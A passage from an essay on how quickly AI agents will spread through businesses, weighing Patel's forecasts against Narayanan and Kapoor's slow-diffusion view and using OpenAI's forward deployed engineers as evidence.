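In his November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel brought his forecasts forward. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Computers can check proofs, as they can check code, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about AI's ability to negotiate or manage. A forecast of ability is also a forecast of adoption only if ability is the main obstacle, as Patel thought in 2025.

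Others expect better agents to remove many of these barriers. An agent that writes software can connect an old purchasing database to a new system, and one that can operate a computer through its screen may not need the connection. An agent could also read ten years of correspondence with suppliers, write a draft of the department's unwritten rules and ask the clerks to correct it. Bandara and colleagues report that AI has already made agents much cheaper to build, and that the hard part is now deciding what to automate. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects bottleneck tasks to delay the productivity gains, but thinks reorganization, training and better tools will reveal those gains "sooner than later".

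The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he works out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. If firms have the same experience, use could spread abruptly from one task to the next. New firms may also drive such changes because they have no old process to protect. McElheran and colleagues found that younger businesses coped better with AI than older ones, so a department that never reorganizes may lose its customers to a competitor that started with agents.

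Narayanan and Kapoor answer that as AI takes over a decision, that decision stops giving a firm an advantage over its competitors, and people move on to harder ones. They also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of delay are obvious. The example fits public bodies and shared infrastructure, where many parties must agree to any change, better than it fits an accounts department, whose head can change most of its procedures. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts their points about slow diffusion and unreliable models but objects that they use these points to understate AI's impact.

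These views differ most over what happens to the untouched part of a process. If people must keep 60% of the hours because of responsibility and trust, better models will bring little more speed. If the 60% is mostly work that agents can't yet do, it will shrink as they improve, and the gains could arrive suddenly. Each view is probably right about some tasks. For example, agents seem to lack the ability to learn a supplier's habits, while a person signs the accounts because someone must be responsible for them.

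### Engineers on loan

AI companies would save a great deal of money if customers could adopt agents without help, so the help they provide suggests that customers need it. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' businesses. According to AI as Normal Technology, they have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized advice about applying pesticides. OpenAI has since launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies, and a Deployment Company that also sends engineers to customers.

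Narayanan and Kapoor take such work as a sign that AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they must help customers adopt the technology, instead of waiting for a model that makes the barriers irrelevant. The work does suggest that today's agents cannot remove the barriers by themselves. If an agent could discover a firm's unwritten rules and connect itself to the old systems, OpenAI would not need to send engineers.

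Sending engineers to customers fits Patel's 2025 argument equally well. An engineer who spends months with a customer learns the exceptions, writes them down and corrects the agent when it goes wrong. Patel thought the model could not do this kind of learning. A supplier might also send engineers to win large contracts or to find out which products to build next.

Sending engineers to each customer is a slow way to spread a technology. A supplier with 1,000 engineers, working in pairs for six months at each customer, could serve 1,000 firms a year. It could go faster if the tenth bank needed much less help than the first, or if agents took over part of the engineers' work. The number of engineer-hours per customer would therefore be a good measure of whether better models are reducing the barriers. A steep fall would support those who expect agents to overcome the barriers themselves, while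 little change would support Narayanan and Kapoor. AI companies have these figures but don't publish them.
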